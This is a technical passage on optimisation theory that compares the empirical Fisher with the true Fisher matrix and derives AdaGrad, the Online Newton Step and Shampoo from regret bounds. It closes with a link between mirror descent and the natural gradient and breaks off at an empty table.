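The empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared error. These weights vanish as the errors shrink, so the matrix loses the close match to the Hessian that usually justifies a Gauss-Newton matrix. Kunstner and colleagues propose amending the definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix to require that the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output can reach zero. This would exclude the empirical Fisher because the slope of −log p is never zero.

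To see how this weighting distorts a step, suppose that two parameters each control the prediction on a different example, and the errors are 1 and 0.1. Summed over the examples, the gradient is (1, 0.1) and F is the identity, so the natural gradient is also (1, 0.1). The empirical Fisher has diagonal entries 1 and 0.01, and its inverse turns the gradient into (1, 10). With η = 0.1, the step changes the errors to 0.9 and −0.9. The second prediction, which was nearly right, becomes much worse, and the loss rises from 0.505 to 0.81.

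A second argument is that the two matrices agree near a minimum, but this requires a correct model and enough data. Kunstner and colleagues add that good performance is not evidence of a correct model. In their logistic regression examples, the incorrect models had at least 85% accuracy, while the correct model had only 73%. For the incorrect models, the two matrices differed even at the minimum.

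Agreement is even less likely far from a minimum. Kunstner and colleagues trained linear models on three small datasets, with damping. On one dataset, the empirical Fisher was a good substitute for F. On another, it gave roughly the right direction but poor step lengths, and on the third it sometimes gave a direction almost opposite to the natural gradient.

They recommend the true Fisher matrix in almost all cases where the aim is to capture curvature. Sampling one outcome per input from the model is enough for an unbiased estimate. This takes no more computation than calculating the empirical Fisher from scratch, but it needs an extra backward pass if training has already produced the gradients for the observed outcomes.

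### Defences and repairs

*FAdam* (2024) presents Adam as a natural gradient optimiser that uses the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. But Adam divides by the square root of its squared-gradient average, so it would not follow the natural gradient even if F were diagonal and the average matched it exactly. Kunstner and colleagues point out that the square root avoids the exploding steps in Martens's example but takes the method further from the natural gradient.

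Another defence of the empirical Fisher is that it approaches F in networks large enough to fit the training data exactly. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a survey of training methods, makes this claim, though it acknowledges that the two matrices can differ greatly. The claim is false for squared error, because F generally stays positive as the empirical Fisher goes to zero.

For classification, both matrices vanish, but at different rates. If a yes/no classifier gives probability p to "yes" on an example labelled "yes", that example has weight (1 − p)² in the empirical Fisher and p(1 − p) in F. At p = 0.99 the first weight is 99 times smaller than the second, so its inverse is 99 times larger. The average weights would agree if one in every hundred such examples were labelled "no", as a prediction of 0.99 implies, but a network that has fitted every training label has no such "no" examples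 in its training set.

For this reason, *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) avoids the empirical Fisher in nearly all its measurements of a network's geometry. It uses labels drawn from the model instead, with at least 100 samples for each parameter in the block under study. The paper explains that observed labels would contaminate the estimate with the training error.

Wu, Yu and colleagues try to repair the empirical Fisher in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024), while still using only observed labels. They show that, if there are more parameters than examples and damping is negligible, a step with the empirical Fisher reduces the loss on every example by the same amount to first order. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient, so the parameters must move a long way to achieve that reduction, as they did for the error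 of 0.1 above.

Their improved version, iEF, makes the reduction in each example's loss proportional to the squared gradient of that loss with respect to the model's raw outputs. For squared error, this squared gradient is the squared prediction error. In the two-example case, iEF gives the natural gradient, (1, 0.1), and Wu and colleagues prove that the two methods agree for least-squares regression in general. For classifiers, iEF approximates the Jacobian-only Gauss-Newton method rather than the natural gradient. Their convergence guarantee is also weaker for classifiers. After training time τ, the probability of the correct label is within about 2/τ of 1, whereas strongly convex losses converge exponentially.

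Wu and colleagues tested iEF by fine-tuning the language model T5-base and an image model. The iEF steps were consistently closer to the exact natural gradient than steps based on the empirical Fisher. They were also closer than steps based on one sampled label per example, so the unbiased estimate Kunstner and colleagues recommend can be too noisy to give the better step. As an optimiser, iEF had the best test performance and the lowest training loss on most tasks, in comparisons that included well-tuned AdamW and Adafactor.

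The matrices in popular optimisers differ from the empirical Fisher in one more respect. AdaGrad, Adam and Shampoo, which approximates AdaGrad's full matrix with two smaller factors for each weight matrix, all use outer products of batch gradients. For a batch of B independent examples, the expected outer product of the average gradient is

∇L ∇Lᵀ + (gradient covariance)/B.

The mean gradient dominates more as the batch grows. *Purifying Shampoo* (2025) describes the two changes that would turn AdaGrad's full matrix into a Fisher matrix. The first is to sum outer products over single examples, which gives a form of the empirical Fisher, and the second is to replace the observed outcomes with an expectation under the model. Tensor Normal Training, a variant of Shampoo, uses this approach.

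Lin and colleagues keep the batch gradient but reinterpret it by treating all the labels in a batch as one joint outcome. If the model generates the labels, the gradients on different examples are independent with mean zero, so the Fisher matrix of the joint outcome is the sum of the single-example Fisher matrices. Replacing the generated labels with the observed ones gives the outer product of the summed gradient, a new kind of empirical Fisher. This interpretation also determines the scale of the matrix. If the loss is an average over B examples, the outer product of its gradient must be multiplied by B. The step then no longer depends on the scale of the loss, even without a square root.

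They used this correction to remove the root from RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam. With modern learning-rate schedules and tuning, the new method generalised about as well as SGD on convolutional networks, where the versions with a root did worse. On vision transformers it matched the versions with a root. The root still helped in the setting where it was first introduced, with a constant learning rate and a preconditioner that starts at zero.

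These results show that good training does not always require the root. They are weaker evidence that the empirical Fisher captures curvature, because the new method starts its preconditioner at 1 and averages over past steps. Both features help prevent the exploding steps in Martens's example, even if the matrix does not capture curvature.

### Gradient noise as a reason to rescale

Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the empirical Fisher may work because it includes the gradient covariance, which contains information about which directions are noisy in the actual data. This reason is unrelated to curvature. They call the name "a fateful historical misnomer" and prefer to describe the matrix as the second moment of the gradient.

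In *Topmoumoute online natural gradient algorithm* (TONGA), Le Roux, Manzagol and Bengio (2007) derive a preconditioner from gradient noise alone. They model the training gradient g, an average over N examples, as a Gaussian sample whose mean is the population gradient and whose covariance is C/N. They look for the direction v that is least likely to increase the loss on new data.

Without any prior information, the component of the true gradient along v is Gaussian with mean vᵀg and variance vᵀCv/N. A small step along v increases the loss if this component is positive. The safest direction therefore makes

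vᵀg / √(vᵀCv)

as negative as possible, and the solution is v = −C⁻¹g. Le Roux and colleagues obtain the same direction with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, whatever the prior's variance σ². They obtain it again in a frequentist version that restricts v to linear functions of g.

The answer changes if the aim is the largest expected decrease in the loss for a step of fixed length. The best direction is then

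v ∝ −(I + C/(Nσ²))⁻¹g,

which approaches the ordinary gradient as N grows. This exposes a weakness in the first criterion. With many examples, almost any reasonable direction is nearly certain to reduce the loss, yet the criterion still demands the full correction by C⁻¹ for a negligible gain in safety.

Le Roux and colleagues call their direction the natural gradient because they identify Amari's metric with the covariance of the gradients. Pascanu and Bengio (2013), in *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks*, reject this identification. Amari's metric measures how the model's distribution changes, and it is not clear that a matrix built from observed outcomes does the same. The two matrices are equal at the true parameters of a correct model, so the noise argument supports the natural gradient there.

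The derivation calls for the covariance around the mean, but TONGA uses the second moment for numerical stability. If g is the mean gradient, this does not affect the direction, because

(C + ggᵀ)⁻¹g = C⁻¹g / (1 + gᵀC⁻¹g).

Centring the empirical Fisher changes only the length of the step when the gradient is multiplied by the matrix's inverse, but generally changes the direction when the inverse square root is used. The difference may be small in practice. *A Stable Whitening Optimizer for Efficient Neural Network Training* (2025), which whitens with the square root of the empirical Fisher, reports that centring the matrix made no practical difference.

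In its first experiments, TONGA approximated the whole matrix by a few of its leading eigenvectors. It did no better than SGD and was sensitive to its settings. Le Roux and colleagues then approximated a separate block for each unit's weights, and this version learned MNIST much faster than SGD in computing time. They attribute the difference to the quality of the approximation. In a network with 2,176 parameters, the blocks contained under 2% of the matrix's entries but captured about 65% of its squared magnitude, while the diagonal captured 20%.

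### A quadratic with uneven noise

In models like the two-parameter example, noise and curvature are large in the same directions, so it is hard to tell which of them justifies a preconditioner. Parshakova, Gower and Orenstein (2026), in *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening*, separate them with the loss ½‖w‖² and the stochastic gradient

g = w + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian with covariance diag(0.1, 100).

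The curvature is the identity matrix, so Newton's method doesn't rescale the gradient and takes the same steps as gradient descent. The noise variance is 1,000 times as large in the second coordinate as in the first. Parshakova and colleagues ran SGD and whitened SGD for 300 steps, each with its best step size. SGD took large, erratic steps in the second coordinate, while whitened SGD moved more steadily towards the minimum.

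We can use TONGA's criterion to compare the kinds of rescaling here. Suppose a single stochastic gradient is (1, 1) and we know nothing else about the true gradient. For each kind of rescaling, the table gives the chance that a small step lowers the loss and the expected decrease in loss per unit of step length.

| Step | Direction, before the change of sign | Chance of lowering the loss | Expected decrease per unit length |
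|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, g | (1, 1) | 58% | 1.41 |
| Whitened gradient, C^(−1/2)g | (3.16, 0.1) | 98.9% | 1.03 |
| Full inverse, C⁻¹g | (10, 0.01) | 99.9% | 1.00 |

Most of the gain in safety comes from the square root. If g were an average over 10,000 such gradients, all three steps would almost certainly lower the loss, and the ordinary gradient would be the best choice.

Over many steps with a constant step size, whitening helps only in the quiet coordinate. SGD with η = 0.004 settles at an expected loss of about 0.10 and takes about 575 steps to cut the starting error tenfold in each coordinate. Whitened SGD with η = 0.039 settles at about the same loss, but takes only 18 steps to cut the error tenfold in the quiet coordinate and about 590 in the noisy one. The full inverse overcorrects, because η must be below 0.2 to keep the quiet coordinate stable, and cutting the error tenfold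 in the noisy coordinate then takes more than 1,100 steps.

The case for rescaling also depends on keeping the step size constant. With a step size of 1/k, plain SGD on this loss computes a running average. Its first step removes the starting error, and its expected loss after k steps is about 50/k. By the earlier result on averaging, no fixed preconditioner can improve on this rate in the long run. Noise is therefore a reason to rescale when the optimiser neither averages its parameters nor reduces its step size quickly enough, as often happens in practice.

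Gradient whitening and the natural gradient differ even when the model is correct, as a small change to the example shows. The loss ½‖w‖² corresponds to a Gaussian model with unit variance in both coordinates. If the model uses the true variances instead, its log-loss divides the squared error in each coordinate by that coordinate's variance. The Fisher matrix, the Hessian and the gradient covariance are then all equal to diag(10, 0.01). The natural gradient is w + ξ, which with a step size of 1/k gives the running average again. The whitened gradient is diag(0.1, 100)^(−1/2)(w + ξ), the same uneven step as before. The natural gradient treats the coordinates alike because the log-loss already accounts for their noise, whereas gradient whitening still scales w + ξ by a smaller factor in the noisier coordinate.

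Noise arguments also disagree about the right power of the matrix. TONGA's criterion leads to the inverse. Another criterion, which Kunstner and colleagues discuss, is to choose the factor for each coordinate that makes the rescaled stochastic gradient as close as possible to the true gradient in mean square. This factor is

m²/(m² + s²),

where m is the true gradient in that coordinate and s² is the variance of the noise. At w = (1, 1) in the example, the factors are 0.91 and 0.01. They shrink as w approaches the minimum, so the rule reduces its own step size, but computing them requires the true gradient, which is unknown.

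Parshakova and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance of the gradients by fitting a Gaussian distribution that changes slowly during training. The fit has a Bayesian interpretation, and with a diagonal covariance it leads to a method very close to Adam. However, the fit determines only the mean and covariance, and the inverse square root is a separate choice. Using it gives the random part of the step the same variance in every direction, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't solve either optimisation problem above. Online learning provides a stronger derivation of the square root, based on a regret bound.

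## Regret bounds and the choice of preconditioner

Online learning gives a reason to precondition that doesn't require a correct model or assumptions about noise. The preconditioner appears in an upper bound on the learner's regret, so the learner can choose the matrix that makes the bound small. This leads to AdaGrad's inverse square root for general convex losses, and to the full inverse, as in the natural gradient, for losses with a certain kind of curvature.

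### Online convex optimisation

Online convex optimisation is a repeated game. In round t, the learner chooses parameters θ_t from a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. An opponent then reveals a convex loss function ℓ_t, and the learner pays ℓ_t(θ_t). After T rounds, the regret is

Σ ℓ_t(θ_t) − Σ ℓ_t(θ*),

where θ* is the best fixed choice in hindsight. The losses need not come from any probability distribution, and the opponent may choose them to hurt the learner.

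If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss approaches that of θ* or falls below it. This guarantee also applies to ordinary training, because when the losses come from independent examples, the average of θ₁ to θ_T has expected excess loss at most the expected regret divided by T.

Martin Zinkevich showed in 2003 that gradient descent keeps regret to order √T. *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, Agarwal and Kale, 2007) gives an example in which no method can do better. The learner picks a number θ between −1 and 1, and a coin toss decides whether the loss is θ or −θ. Whatever the learner does, its expected total loss is zero. The best fixed choice in hindsight gains the difference between the number of heads and tails, so the expected regret is about 80 after 10,000 tosses and grows as √T.

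### The bound for preconditioned steps

Let g_t be the gradient of ℓ_t at θ_t. The learner takes the step

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − B⁻¹g_t,

where the preconditioner B now includes the step size. If the step leaves the allowed set, the learner moves to the nearest allowed point, measuring the squared length of a vector v by vᵀBv.

Write e_t = θ_t − θ* for the distance to the comparator. Expanding the square gives

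e_{t+1}ᵀBe_{t+1} ≤ e_tᵀBe_t − 2g_tᵀe_t + g_tᵀB⁻¹g_t.

This is an inequality because moving back into the allowed set can only bring the learner closer to θ*. Convexity means that ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*) is at most g_tᵀe_t. Summing over all rounds cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

regret ≤ ½ e₁ᵀBe₁ + ½ Σ g_tᵀB⁻¹g_t.

The first term is the distance from the starting point to the comparator θ*, measured by B. The second is the size of the gradients, measured by B⁻¹. A large B keeps the steps short, which limits the effect of any one misleading gradient but slows progress toward a distant θ*.

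Plain gradient descent corresponds to B = I/η. If no two allowed points are more than D apart, the best η gives a bound of

D √(Σ ‖g_t‖²),

which is at most D g_max √T when no gradient is longer than g_max.

### A trace penalty gives AdaGrad

Let M_t = g₁g₁ᵀ + … + g_tg_tᵀ be the sum of gradient outer products. The gradient term of the bound is then ½ Tr(M_T B⁻¹). The distance term depends on the unknown θ*, but it is at most ½ D² Tr(B).

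Gupta, Koren and Singer (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Adaptive Regularization in Online and Stochastic Optimization*, turn this trade-off into an algorithm. After each gradient arrives, the learner chooses the B_t that minimises

Tr(M_t B⁻¹) + c² Tr(B).

Setting the derivative to zero gives B⁻¹M_tB⁻¹ = c²I, so M_t = c²B² and

B_t = M_t^(1/2)/c.

The step is −c M_t^(−1/2) g_t. This is full-matrix AdaGrad, which Duchi, Hazan and Singer introduced in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization* (2011), along with a version that needs less computation because it keeps only the diagonal of M_t. They contrast AdaGrad with an earlier algorithm that uses the inverse of a similar matrix without the square root, and they describe the root as "a consequence of our formal analysis".

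Because B_t changes from round to round, the proof needs two more steps. Each change adds ½ e_tᵀ(B_t − B_{t−1})e_t to the distance term. M_t never shrinks in any direction, and neither does its square root, so these additions bring the distance term to at most ½ D² Tr(B_T). For the gradient term, an induction over rounds shows that

Σ g_tᵀB_t⁻¹g_t ≤ Tr(M_T B_T⁻¹) + c² Tr(B_T) = 2c Tr(M_T^(1/2)).

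In one dimension with gradients of size 1 and c = 1, this inequality becomes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T ≤ 2√T. For T = 100, the two sides are 18.6 and 20.

With c = D/√2, the two terms add up to

regret ≤ √2 D Tr(M_T^(1/2)).

The same argument gives a bound of D Tr(M_T^(1/2)) for a learner who knew all the gradients in advance and chose the best fixed B. The bound for a learner without that knowledge is larger by only a factor of √2. For a fixed number of parameters, it grows as √T, a rate that the coin example shows is unavoidable.

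The same reasoning can lead to a preconditioner other than the root. With a fixed B, the distance term is at most ½ D² times the largest eigenvalue of B, a tighter bound than the one using the trace. Penalising that eigenvalue would select a multiple of the identity, because raising the other eigenvalues to match it reduces the gradient term without increasing the penalty. This gives gradient descent with the step size c/√(Σ ‖g_s‖²), as Gupta and colleagues mention in a footnote. The trace matters when B_t changes, because each change may be in a new direction and their contributions to the distance term then add up.

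Gupta and colleagues also consider penalties on Tr(B^p), which lead to other powers of M_t. They conclude that p = 1, which gives the square root, has the best bound. But their proof leaves out a factor of √((p + 1)/p), which falls from √2 at p = 1 towards 1 as p grows. With that factor included, p = 2 gives a slightly smaller bound if M_T has equal eigenvalues. The square root is therefore best only to within a factor of √2. They also warn that other powers may work better on real problems.

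### Rare features

AdaGrad's advantage over gradient descent is clearest when some features are rare. In the diagonal version, the step size for a parameter falls only when its gradient is nonzero, so the parameter for a feature that has appeared four times still has a large step size after a million rounds.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose parameters all lie between −1 and 1. Suppose there are 10,000 features and feature i appears with probability 1/i². The regret bound for diagonal AdaGrad is then about 28√T, while the bound they use for gradient descent is about 363√T.

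Another example compares the losses themselves. One feature appears alone for many rounds, until the step size of gradient descent has fallen to 0.01. The other features then appear one at a time. AdaGrad learns each of them from a single example, with a loss of 1. Gradient descent approaches the right value in steps of at most 0.01, and incurs a total loss of at least 50 on each feature that keeps appearing. Full-matrix AdaGrad has the same advantage over gradient descent in a rotated version of the example, where the informative directions are combinations of features.

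### Exp-concave losses

A learner can do much better than √T if the losses are curved. The simplest such condition is strong convexity, meaning that each loss has curvature of at least some μ > 0 in every direction. Hazan and colleagues prove that gradient descent with step size 1/(μt) then has regret of at most

(g_max²/2μ)(1 + log T).

Strong convexity is often too much to ask of a single example. In linear regression with one output, an example has curvature only along its own input vector and none in the other directions. A weaker condition covers this case. A loss is α-exp-concave if exp(−αℓ(θ)) is a concave function of θ. Differentiating twice shows that this is equivalent to

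∇²ℓ ⪰ α g gᵀ,

which means that the loss has curvature of at least α times the squared slope in every direction. A direction in which the loss is flat needs no curvature.

For log-loss with α = 1, exp(−ℓ) is p(y | x, θ), so the condition is that the probability of the observed outcome is concave in θ. This holds when the probability is linear in the parameters, as when θ contains the weights of a mixture of fixed forecasters. The loss has the same form in choosing a portfolio of shares to maximise the growth of wealth, and in *Bet on Features* (2026), which audits forecasts by betting against them.

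Other log-losses satisfy the condition with a smaller α, as long as predictions cannot be too badly wrong:

- For a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean that is linear in θ, α is one over the largest squared prediction error. If errors never exceed 3, α = 1/9.
- For logistic regression, α is the smallest value of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the observed label. If p can fall to 1%, α is about 0.01.

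The information identity explains why log-loss and exp-concavity fit together. Averaged over outcomes drawn from the model, ∇²ℓ and g gᵀ are equal, so the condition holds on average with α = 1. Exp-concavity requires something similar for every single outcome. It also follows that no α above 1 can work for every outcome, unless the predictions do not depend on θ at all.

### A log-determinant penalty gives the Online Newton Step

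If a loss is α-exp-concave, Hazan and colleagues show that it lies above a parabola built from its own gradient. In each round,

ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*) ≤ g_tᵀe_t − (β/2)(g_tᵀe_t)²,

where β is half the smaller of α and 1/(4 g_max D). Compared with plain convexity, the learner gains the last term.

This gain can pay for changes to the preconditioner. A change from B_{t−1} to B_t costs ½ e_tᵀ(B_t − B_{t−1})e_t. If the change is exactly βg_tg_tᵀ, the cost is (β/2)(g_tᵀe_t)², and the two terms cancel. The preconditioner is then

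B_t = βM_t,

where M_t now includes a small starting multiple of the identity, εI, to make it invertible. The step is −(1/β)M_t⁻¹g_t. Hazan and colleagues call this algorithm the Online Newton Step.

Gupta and colleagues obtain the same matrix from their scheme by replacing the trace penalty with a log-determinant. Minimising

Tr(M_t B⁻¹) + (1/β) log det B

gives B = βM_t. Under the trace penalty, doubling a large eigenvalue of B costs more than doubling a small one. Under the log-determinant, doubling any eigenvalue costs the same.

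That difference determines how each method responds to a change of units. A linear change of parameters adds a constant to log det B and leaves Tr(M_tB⁻¹) unchanged, so the Online Newton Step makes the same predictions in any units, apart from the effect of εI and of the limits on θ. The trace of B is a sum of eigenvalues that depend on the parameters' units, so AdaGrad depends on those units too. The regret argument therefore leads to a step with the natural gradient's linear invariance only when the losses are curved enough to remove the Euclidean distance to θ* from the main part of the bound.

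What remains is the gradient term, which satisfies

Σ g_tᵀM_t⁻¹g_t ≤ n log(1 + g_max²T/ε),

where n is the number of parameters. In one dimension with gradients of size 1, this is the familiar fact that 1 + ½ + … + 1/T grows like log T. The full guarantee of Hazan and colleagues is

regret ≤ 5(1/α + g_max D) n log T.

### Where the step-size schedules come from

Neither algorithm needs a separate schedule for reducing the step size. If the gradients stay about the same size, M_t is roughly tC, where C is the average outer product. The two steps are then

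−(c/√t) C^(−1/2)g_t (AdaGrad), −(1/(βt)) C⁻¹g_t (Online Newton Step).

The 1/√t and 1/t schedules both come from the growth of M_t. If the gradients shrink during training, M_t grows more slowly, so the step size decays more slowly.

Near the true parameters of a correct model, C equals the Fisher matrix F. AdaGrad then takes a whitened-gradient step, while the Online Newton Step follows the natural gradient with Amari's 1/t schedule scaled by 1/β. The curvature of the losses determines whether the regret argument supports the square root or the full inverse. Martens cites the Online Newton Step in support of the full inverse, because the losses used for neural networks typically satisfy its stronger assumptions near an optimum, at least with a standard penalty on the size of the weights.

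### How much the logarithm is worth

The logarithmic bound has a large constant. With ten parameters, α = 1 and g_max D = 1, it falls below the bound for gradient descent, g_max D √T, only after about 2.1 million rounds. A version of the bound by Gupta and colleagues, with smaller constants, does so after about 340,000 rounds. These are worst-case guarantees, so the algorithm may overtake gradient descent much earlier.

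The bound also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and each update takes time at least quadratic in that number, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out. For a million parameters, M_t has a trillion entries.

Martens adds that gradient descent also achieves a logarithmic rate for strongly convex losses, so the rate alone does not distinguish it from the Online Newton Step. The bounds differ in their constants, and gradient descent's constant grows with the condition number. In the two-parameter example used throughout, μ is 0.00134, so gradient descent's bound is about 373 g_max²(1 + log T). *Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) states that gradient descent's general guarantee is only of order √T for losses that are exp-concave but not strongly convex, such as the squared error on a single example.

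Martens also compares the result with Amari's efficiency theorem. An excess loss of n/(2k) at step k adds up to about (n/2) log T over T steps, at least ten times smaller than the bound of Hazan and colleagues. But Amari's theorem assumes a correct model and the exact Fisher matrix, whereas the Online Newton Step uses only observed gradients.

### Past gradients and local geometry

M_t adds up gradients from every θ the learner has visited, so it is not an estimate of F at the current parameters. *Towards Guided Descent* describes it as a smoothed version of the empirical Fisher.

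The usual objection to the empirical Fisher, that it can be a poor measure of curvature, matters less here. AdaGrad's bound contains the observed gradients, so M_t is the right matrix for it whether or not M_t resembles a curvature matrix. The Online Newton Step does use M_t to measure curvature, but exp-concavity guarantees that the losses are curved at least that much.

The dependence on the past is a more serious limitation. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) notes that the Online Newton Step uses accumulated rather than local curvature, so it moves very slowly in later rounds unless the curvature is very small. Like Amari's 1/k schedule, the algorithm is slow to follow a change in the best parameters. If they change after 10,000 rounds, moving halfway to the new ones takes roughly another 10,000. Regret as defined here does not fully penalise this slowness, because it compares the algorithm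 with a single fixed θ*.

*Adaptive Gradient Methods with Local Guarantees* (2022) proves a stronger result, a full-matrix regret bound that holds on every interval of rounds. Its method runs many copies of AdaGrad and combines them, weighted by their performance. In the full version, the computation per round grows in proportion to T. A remedy that needs less computation is to gradually reduce the weight of old gradients, as Adam does with its running average. *Structured Preconditioners in Adaptive Optimization* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for methods of this kind, but for a discounted regret in which recent rounds count for more.

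### What happens without convexity

Every bound in this section starts from the inequality ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*) ≤ g_tᵀe_t, which can fail for neural networks. For example, the earlier model with mean ab and a target of 1 has zero gradient at a = b = 0. If AdaGrad starts there, it never moves, so M_T stays at zero and the formula gives a regret bound of zero. The actual regret is T/2, because the loss in every round is ½ at a = b = 0 and zero at a = b = 1.

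The regret argument thus proves results for convex problems, such as linear regression, logistic regression and mixtures. For a deep network, it can at most apply near a good optimum or guide the design of algorithms.

### Why the full matrix may not be the ideal

Full-matrix AdaGrad is too expensive for large networks, and researchers have usually treated cheaper methods as approximations to it. Shampoo is the best-known example. Suppose that a layer has a weight matrix W and that its gradient in round t is a matrix Γ_t of the same shape. Shampoo keeps two sums,

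L_t = Σ Γ_sΓ_sᵀ and R_t = Σ Γ_sᵀΓ_s,

and takes the step −ηL_t^(−1/4) Γ_t R_t^(−1/4). One-sided Shampoo keeps only L_t and takes the step −ηL_t^(−1/2) Γ_t.

Full-matrix AdaGrad has a regret bound proportional to D Tr(M_T^(1/2)), and AdaGrad-Norm, which adapts a single step size, has one proportional to D √Tr(M_T). The second is never larger, apart from constants, so the bounds do not support the view that full-matrix AdaGrad is the ideal and that closer approximations to it should need fewer steps. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes AdaGrad's bound as being as good as that of the best fixed preconditioner in its class, but only when "ignoring the diameter D and dimensionality".

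Xie and colleagues explain this with a general theorem. They restrict the preconditioner to a chosen set of matrices, such as the diagonal ones, and minimise the trace-penalised sum within that set. The regret is then at most a constant times the product of two factors:

- the size of the allowed parameters, measured by the least favourable matrix in the set with trace 1;
- the size of the gradients, measured by the most favourable such matrix.

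A larger set of preconditioners reduces the gradient factor but increases the parameter factor, because there are more matrices to choose from. The theorem requires the set to consist of the symmetric positive semidefinite matrices in a family that is closed under addition and multiplication. This ensures that the chosen preconditioner never shrinks as gradients accumulate. Diagonal matrices and one-sided Shampoo satisfy this condition, but the original two-sided Shampoo does not.

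For one-sided Shampoo, the theorem gives

regret ≤ 2√2 ‖W‖_op Tr(L_T^(1/2)),

where ‖W‖_op is the largest singular value of any allowed W. The 2018 bound for two-sided Shampoo is proportional to

√k ‖W‖_F Tr(L_T^(1/4)) Tr(R_T^(1/4)),

where k is the highest rank of any gradient and ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Xie and colleagues show that, apart from constants, this is never smaller than the one-sided bound. In their worst case, for a layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it is a million times larger.

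The table compares one-sided Shampoo with three versions of AdaGrad for a layer of that size. The last column gives the largest value, up to a constant, that each method's bound can take over a family of noiseless quadratic losses. In this family, the Hessian acts in the same way on every column of W, its trace over one column is at most about 1, and the optimal W has no singular value above 1.

| Method | Numbers in the preconditioner | Regret bound, up to a constant | Bound on excess loss after T steps |
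|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGrad-Norm | 1 | ‖W‖_F √Tr(M_T) | 1,000/T |
| Diagonal AdaGrad | 1 million | (largest entry of W) × (sum of the square roots of M_T's diagonal) | 1,000,000/T |
| Full-matrix AdaGrad | 1 trillion | ‖W‖_F Tr(M_T^(1/2)) | 1,000,000/T |
| One-sided Shampoo | 1 million | ‖W‖_op Tr(L_T^(1/2)) | 1/T |

One-sided Shampoo benefits here because its regret bound uses the largest singular value of W. If all 1,000 singular values are 1, ‖W‖_op is 1, while ‖W‖_F is about 32.

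The ranking can change on other problems. If the allowed set is instead limited by ‖W‖_F ≤ 1 and every gradient is the identity matrix, the full-matrix bound is about 32 times smaller than the one-sided bound. All these comparisons are between upper bounds, so a method with a loose bound may still perform well.

*Matrix AdaGrad* (Zhang, Yu and Zhao, 2026) uses the same trade-off to design a method with one step size for each row of W. Minimising the regret bound row by row makes each step size inversely proportional to the square root of the row's accumulated squared gradients. The resulting bound is tighter than diagonal AdaGrad's when most rows of the gradient are zero. In experiments on deep networks without normalisation layers or residual connections, the row-wise method trained at depths and learning rates where the entry-by-entry version became unstable or failed.

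Xie and colleagues tested their prediction on a linear regression with a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix. The Hessian had a few eigenvalues of 1 and a long tail falling to about one millionth. They ran each method for 100 steps from W = 0, without gradient noise, and tuned the learning rate for each. One-sided Shampoo reached by far the lowest loss and full-matrix AdaGrad the highest, for both the final parameters and the average over all steps. Versions that used running averages instead of sums gave consistent results.

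*Towards Guided Descent* reports that earlier low-rank versions of full-matrix AdaGrad, designed to make the full matrix practical, did not perform significantly better at scale than the diagonal version.

The regression task suits one-sided Shampoo particularly well. After 100 steps, M_t contains 100 gradients, so it describes at most 100 of a million directions. L_t pools the 1,000 columns of every gradient, and in this problem all the columns share the same curvature.

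The experiment is therefore evidence against treating full-matrix AdaGrad as the ideal, but not against the Fisher matrix. For this regression, F has exactly the structure one-sided Shampoo assumes, with the same block for every column. One natural gradient step with the exact F would reach the minimum.

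## Exact links through mirror descent and the Kalman filter

Amari's efficient rule comes from an argument about the variance of an estimate, and the Online Newton Step from an argument about regret. The two rules agree only roughly, near the true parameters of a correct model. Two theorems bring the arguments closer by proving exact equivalences. In suitable coordinates, the natural gradient is the same algorithm as mirror descent, a family of methods that online learning researchers analyse through regret. With a running estimate of the Fisher matrix, the natural gradient is also the same algorithm as a Kalman filter.

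### Mirror descent in dual coordinates

Mirror descent starts from a strictly convex function ψ. The Bregman divergence

D_ψ(θ, θ′) = ψ(θ) − ψ(θ′) − ∇ψ(θ′)ᵀ(θ − θ′)

is the height of ψ at θ above its tangent at θ′. From θ_t, mirror descent moves to the θ that minimises

g_tᵀθ + D_ψ(θ, θ_t)/η.

If ψ is half the squared length of θ, mirror descent is gradient descent. Raskutti and Mukherjee (2013) prove in *The information geometry of mirror descent* that for any smooth ψ, mirror descent is natural gradient descent in a different set of coordinates.

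The proof takes a few lines. Setting the derivative to zero gives

∇ψ(θ_{t+1}) = ∇ψ(θ_t) − ηg_t.

Write m = ∇ψ(θ) for the dual coordinates, so that the step becomes m_{t+1} = m_t − ηg_t. Here g_t is still the gradient with respect to θ. By the chain rule, it equals ∇²ψ(θ_t) times the gradient with respect to m. Let ψ* be the convex conjugate of ψ, the function whose gradient maps m back to θ. Its second derivatives ∇²ψ*(m) are the inverse of ∇²ψ(θ), so

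m_{t+1} = m_t − η [∇²ψ*(m_t)]⁻¹ ∇_m ℓ_t.

This is a natural gradient step in m, with ∇²ψ* as the metric.

The metric is the Fisher matrix if the model is an exponential family with natural parameter θ, and ψ is log Z, where Z is the normalising constant. Then m is the model's mean of a statistic s(y) of the outcome y, often y itself, and D_ψ(θ, θ_t) is the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. The earlier derivation of the natural gradient replaced this divergence with a quadratic approximation. Mirror descent uses the exact divergence in θ, and by the theorem, the quadratic approximation in m gives the same step.

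A Poisson model, which predicts counts, lets us check this by hand. Its natural parameter is θ = log m, where m is the mean count, and ψ(θ) = e^θ. Suppose m = 2, the next count is y = 5 and η = 0.1. The gradient with respect to θ is m − y = −3, so mirror descent moves the mean to 2 + 0.3 = 2.3. The gradient with respect to m is 1 − y/m = −1.5 and the Fisher matrix is 1/m = 0.5, so the natural gradient step in m is also 0.3. The table also shows the natural gradient step in θ.

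| Step size | Mean after mirror descent in θ | Mean after natural gradient in m | Mean after natural gradient in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
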